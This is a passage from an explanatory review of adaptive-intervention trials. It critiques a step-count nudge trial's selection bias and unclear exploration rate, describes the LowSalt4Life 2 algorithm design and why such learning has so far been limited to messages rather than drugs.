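The analysis covered a selected group. Only 7,711 of those randomized, or 57% (the paper gives 68%), had enough data and met the entry criteria. The share was 55% in the group without nudges and 59% in the learning group, and the researchers found that data were not missing purely by chance. Participants were 86% women, and all had volunteered and already owned a tracker. Pooling also makes the learning group's results depend on one another, so the intervals may understate the true uncertainty.

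It is also unclear how much the algorithm explored. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of choosing a nudge at random and set it at 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most nudges random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which fits the opposite definition, under which 20% to 30% of nudges were random. If most nudges were random, the trial tested only limited personalization, and more might have worked better.

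In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the learning group rated the nudges' customization and relevance favorably, compared with 27% in the random group. However, 11% of respondents in the group without nudges also rated them favorably, although they had received none.

Random nudges added only 63 steps, and may have added none. When messages have so little effect, an algorithm gains little by choosing well among them, however many people it learns from. The algorithm's most influential inputs were fixed facts such as the person's usual steps, weight and age. This suggests that it mostly sorted people into types, although Lee and colleagues credit its success to adapting as circumstances change.

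### The salt trial

LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure, shows that problems can arise before a trial has any results. The app notices when someone arrives at a grocery store or restaurant and may send a reminder about salt. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which randomizes people to the app with or without these reminders. After two months, half of the reminder group switches to a version in which a Thompson sampling algorithm decides when to send reminders.

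The first problem was choosing a reward. No sensor can tell whether someone has bought low-salt food, and the team thought that asking participants each time would be too much of a burden, so they used whether the person opened the app within 30 minutes of a reminder. Early in the trial, this is a fair sign that the person is thinking about salt. But someone who has learned which foods to buy no longer needs the app, so the algorithm will count the reminder as a failure even though the program has succeeded. The team expected that the algorithm might therefore send too few reminders late in the trial, and accepted this because people also tire of reminders.

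Data were scarce as well. Participants were likely to make only two to four relevant trips a week, so two months would produce roughly 16 to 32 decisions per person. Updating the model was also expensive. For both reasons, the team updated each person's rule only twice, two and four months after they joined.

A model with too many terms could also fail outright. With five yes-or-no facts about the situation, a simple model has 6 quantities to estimate, and one that allows pairs of facts to interact has 50. If everyone who got a reminder on a cold weekend opened the app, an ordinary model's estimate of that effect would grow without limit. The team used a statistical prior that pulls estimates toward zero, most strongly for the complicated terms, and added interactions only when there were enough data. Their model also used *partial pooling*, in which each person's rule starts as the group's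 rule and moves away from it as that person's data accumulate. This is a compromise between Oralytics' single rule and a separate rule for each person.

The algorithm also had to act in situations for which it had no data. If a trial began in summer, for example, the algorithm would have no probability to use on the first cold day. The team wrote rules for these situations in advance, such as treating "cold" as "cool" until cold days had occurred. When the phone failed to report some information, the model treated "unknown" as a separate category.

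Monitoring caught one real fault, in which software updates had disrupted data collection. The team fixed it within days and recorded it as a departure from the protocol. To check whether the app sent reminders with the probabilities the algorithm had set, they also grouped decisions by probability and counted the reminders in each group. In three groups, the number of reminders differed from the expected number by more than chance would explain, which the team judged acceptable. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote their paper before the trial ended and do not report whether participants ate less salt.

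### Why the learning has stayed with messages

In all of these trials the algorithm chose a message, a reminder or a kind of phone call. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a trial that looks similar. It will enroll 150 people in rehabilitation after heart trouble and follow them for about 36 weeks. About 75 of them will receive suggestions from a learning algorithm, after an opening phase in which a coin flip decides each suggestion. The patients are sicker than Fitbit users, but the algorithm still only suggests physical activity.

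Messages suit online learning partly because their outcomes come quickly enough that each result could reach the algorithm before the next update. Oralytics had brushing data by the next day, the exercise assistant had step counts after 24 hours, and LowSalt4Life 2 had its outcome after half an hour. However, these outcomes are stand-ins for gum disease, fitness and blood pressure, which take months or years to change.

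The other reason is that messages have a safe default. When the Oralytics software failed, the trial could fall back on a 50% chance of sending a prompt, because sending one and not sending one were both acceptable. This also makes equipoise easy to establish, since no dentist has a firm view on whether a particular patient should get a message tonight. A program that gave vasopressors at random whenever its server failed would kill people. It would need a doctor who could take over the dosing at any moment, and it would have to alert that doctor within minutes, whereas the Oralytics engineers could wait until the next day. Trella and colleagues (2024) note in a footnote that when an action such as giving a drug can have side effects, designers restrict the available actions according to the patient's current state.

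No known trial from 2025 or 2026 used an algorithm that explored with drugs, doses or electrical stimulation and pooled what it learned across patients. The closest is the Montreal insulin trial of 2025, but its app learned only from the person it was treating and did not try doses just to gain information. RL-DITR, the Shanghai insulin system, did not learn during its trial, and REMAP-CAP uses its algorithm only to compare treatments that doctors already accept.
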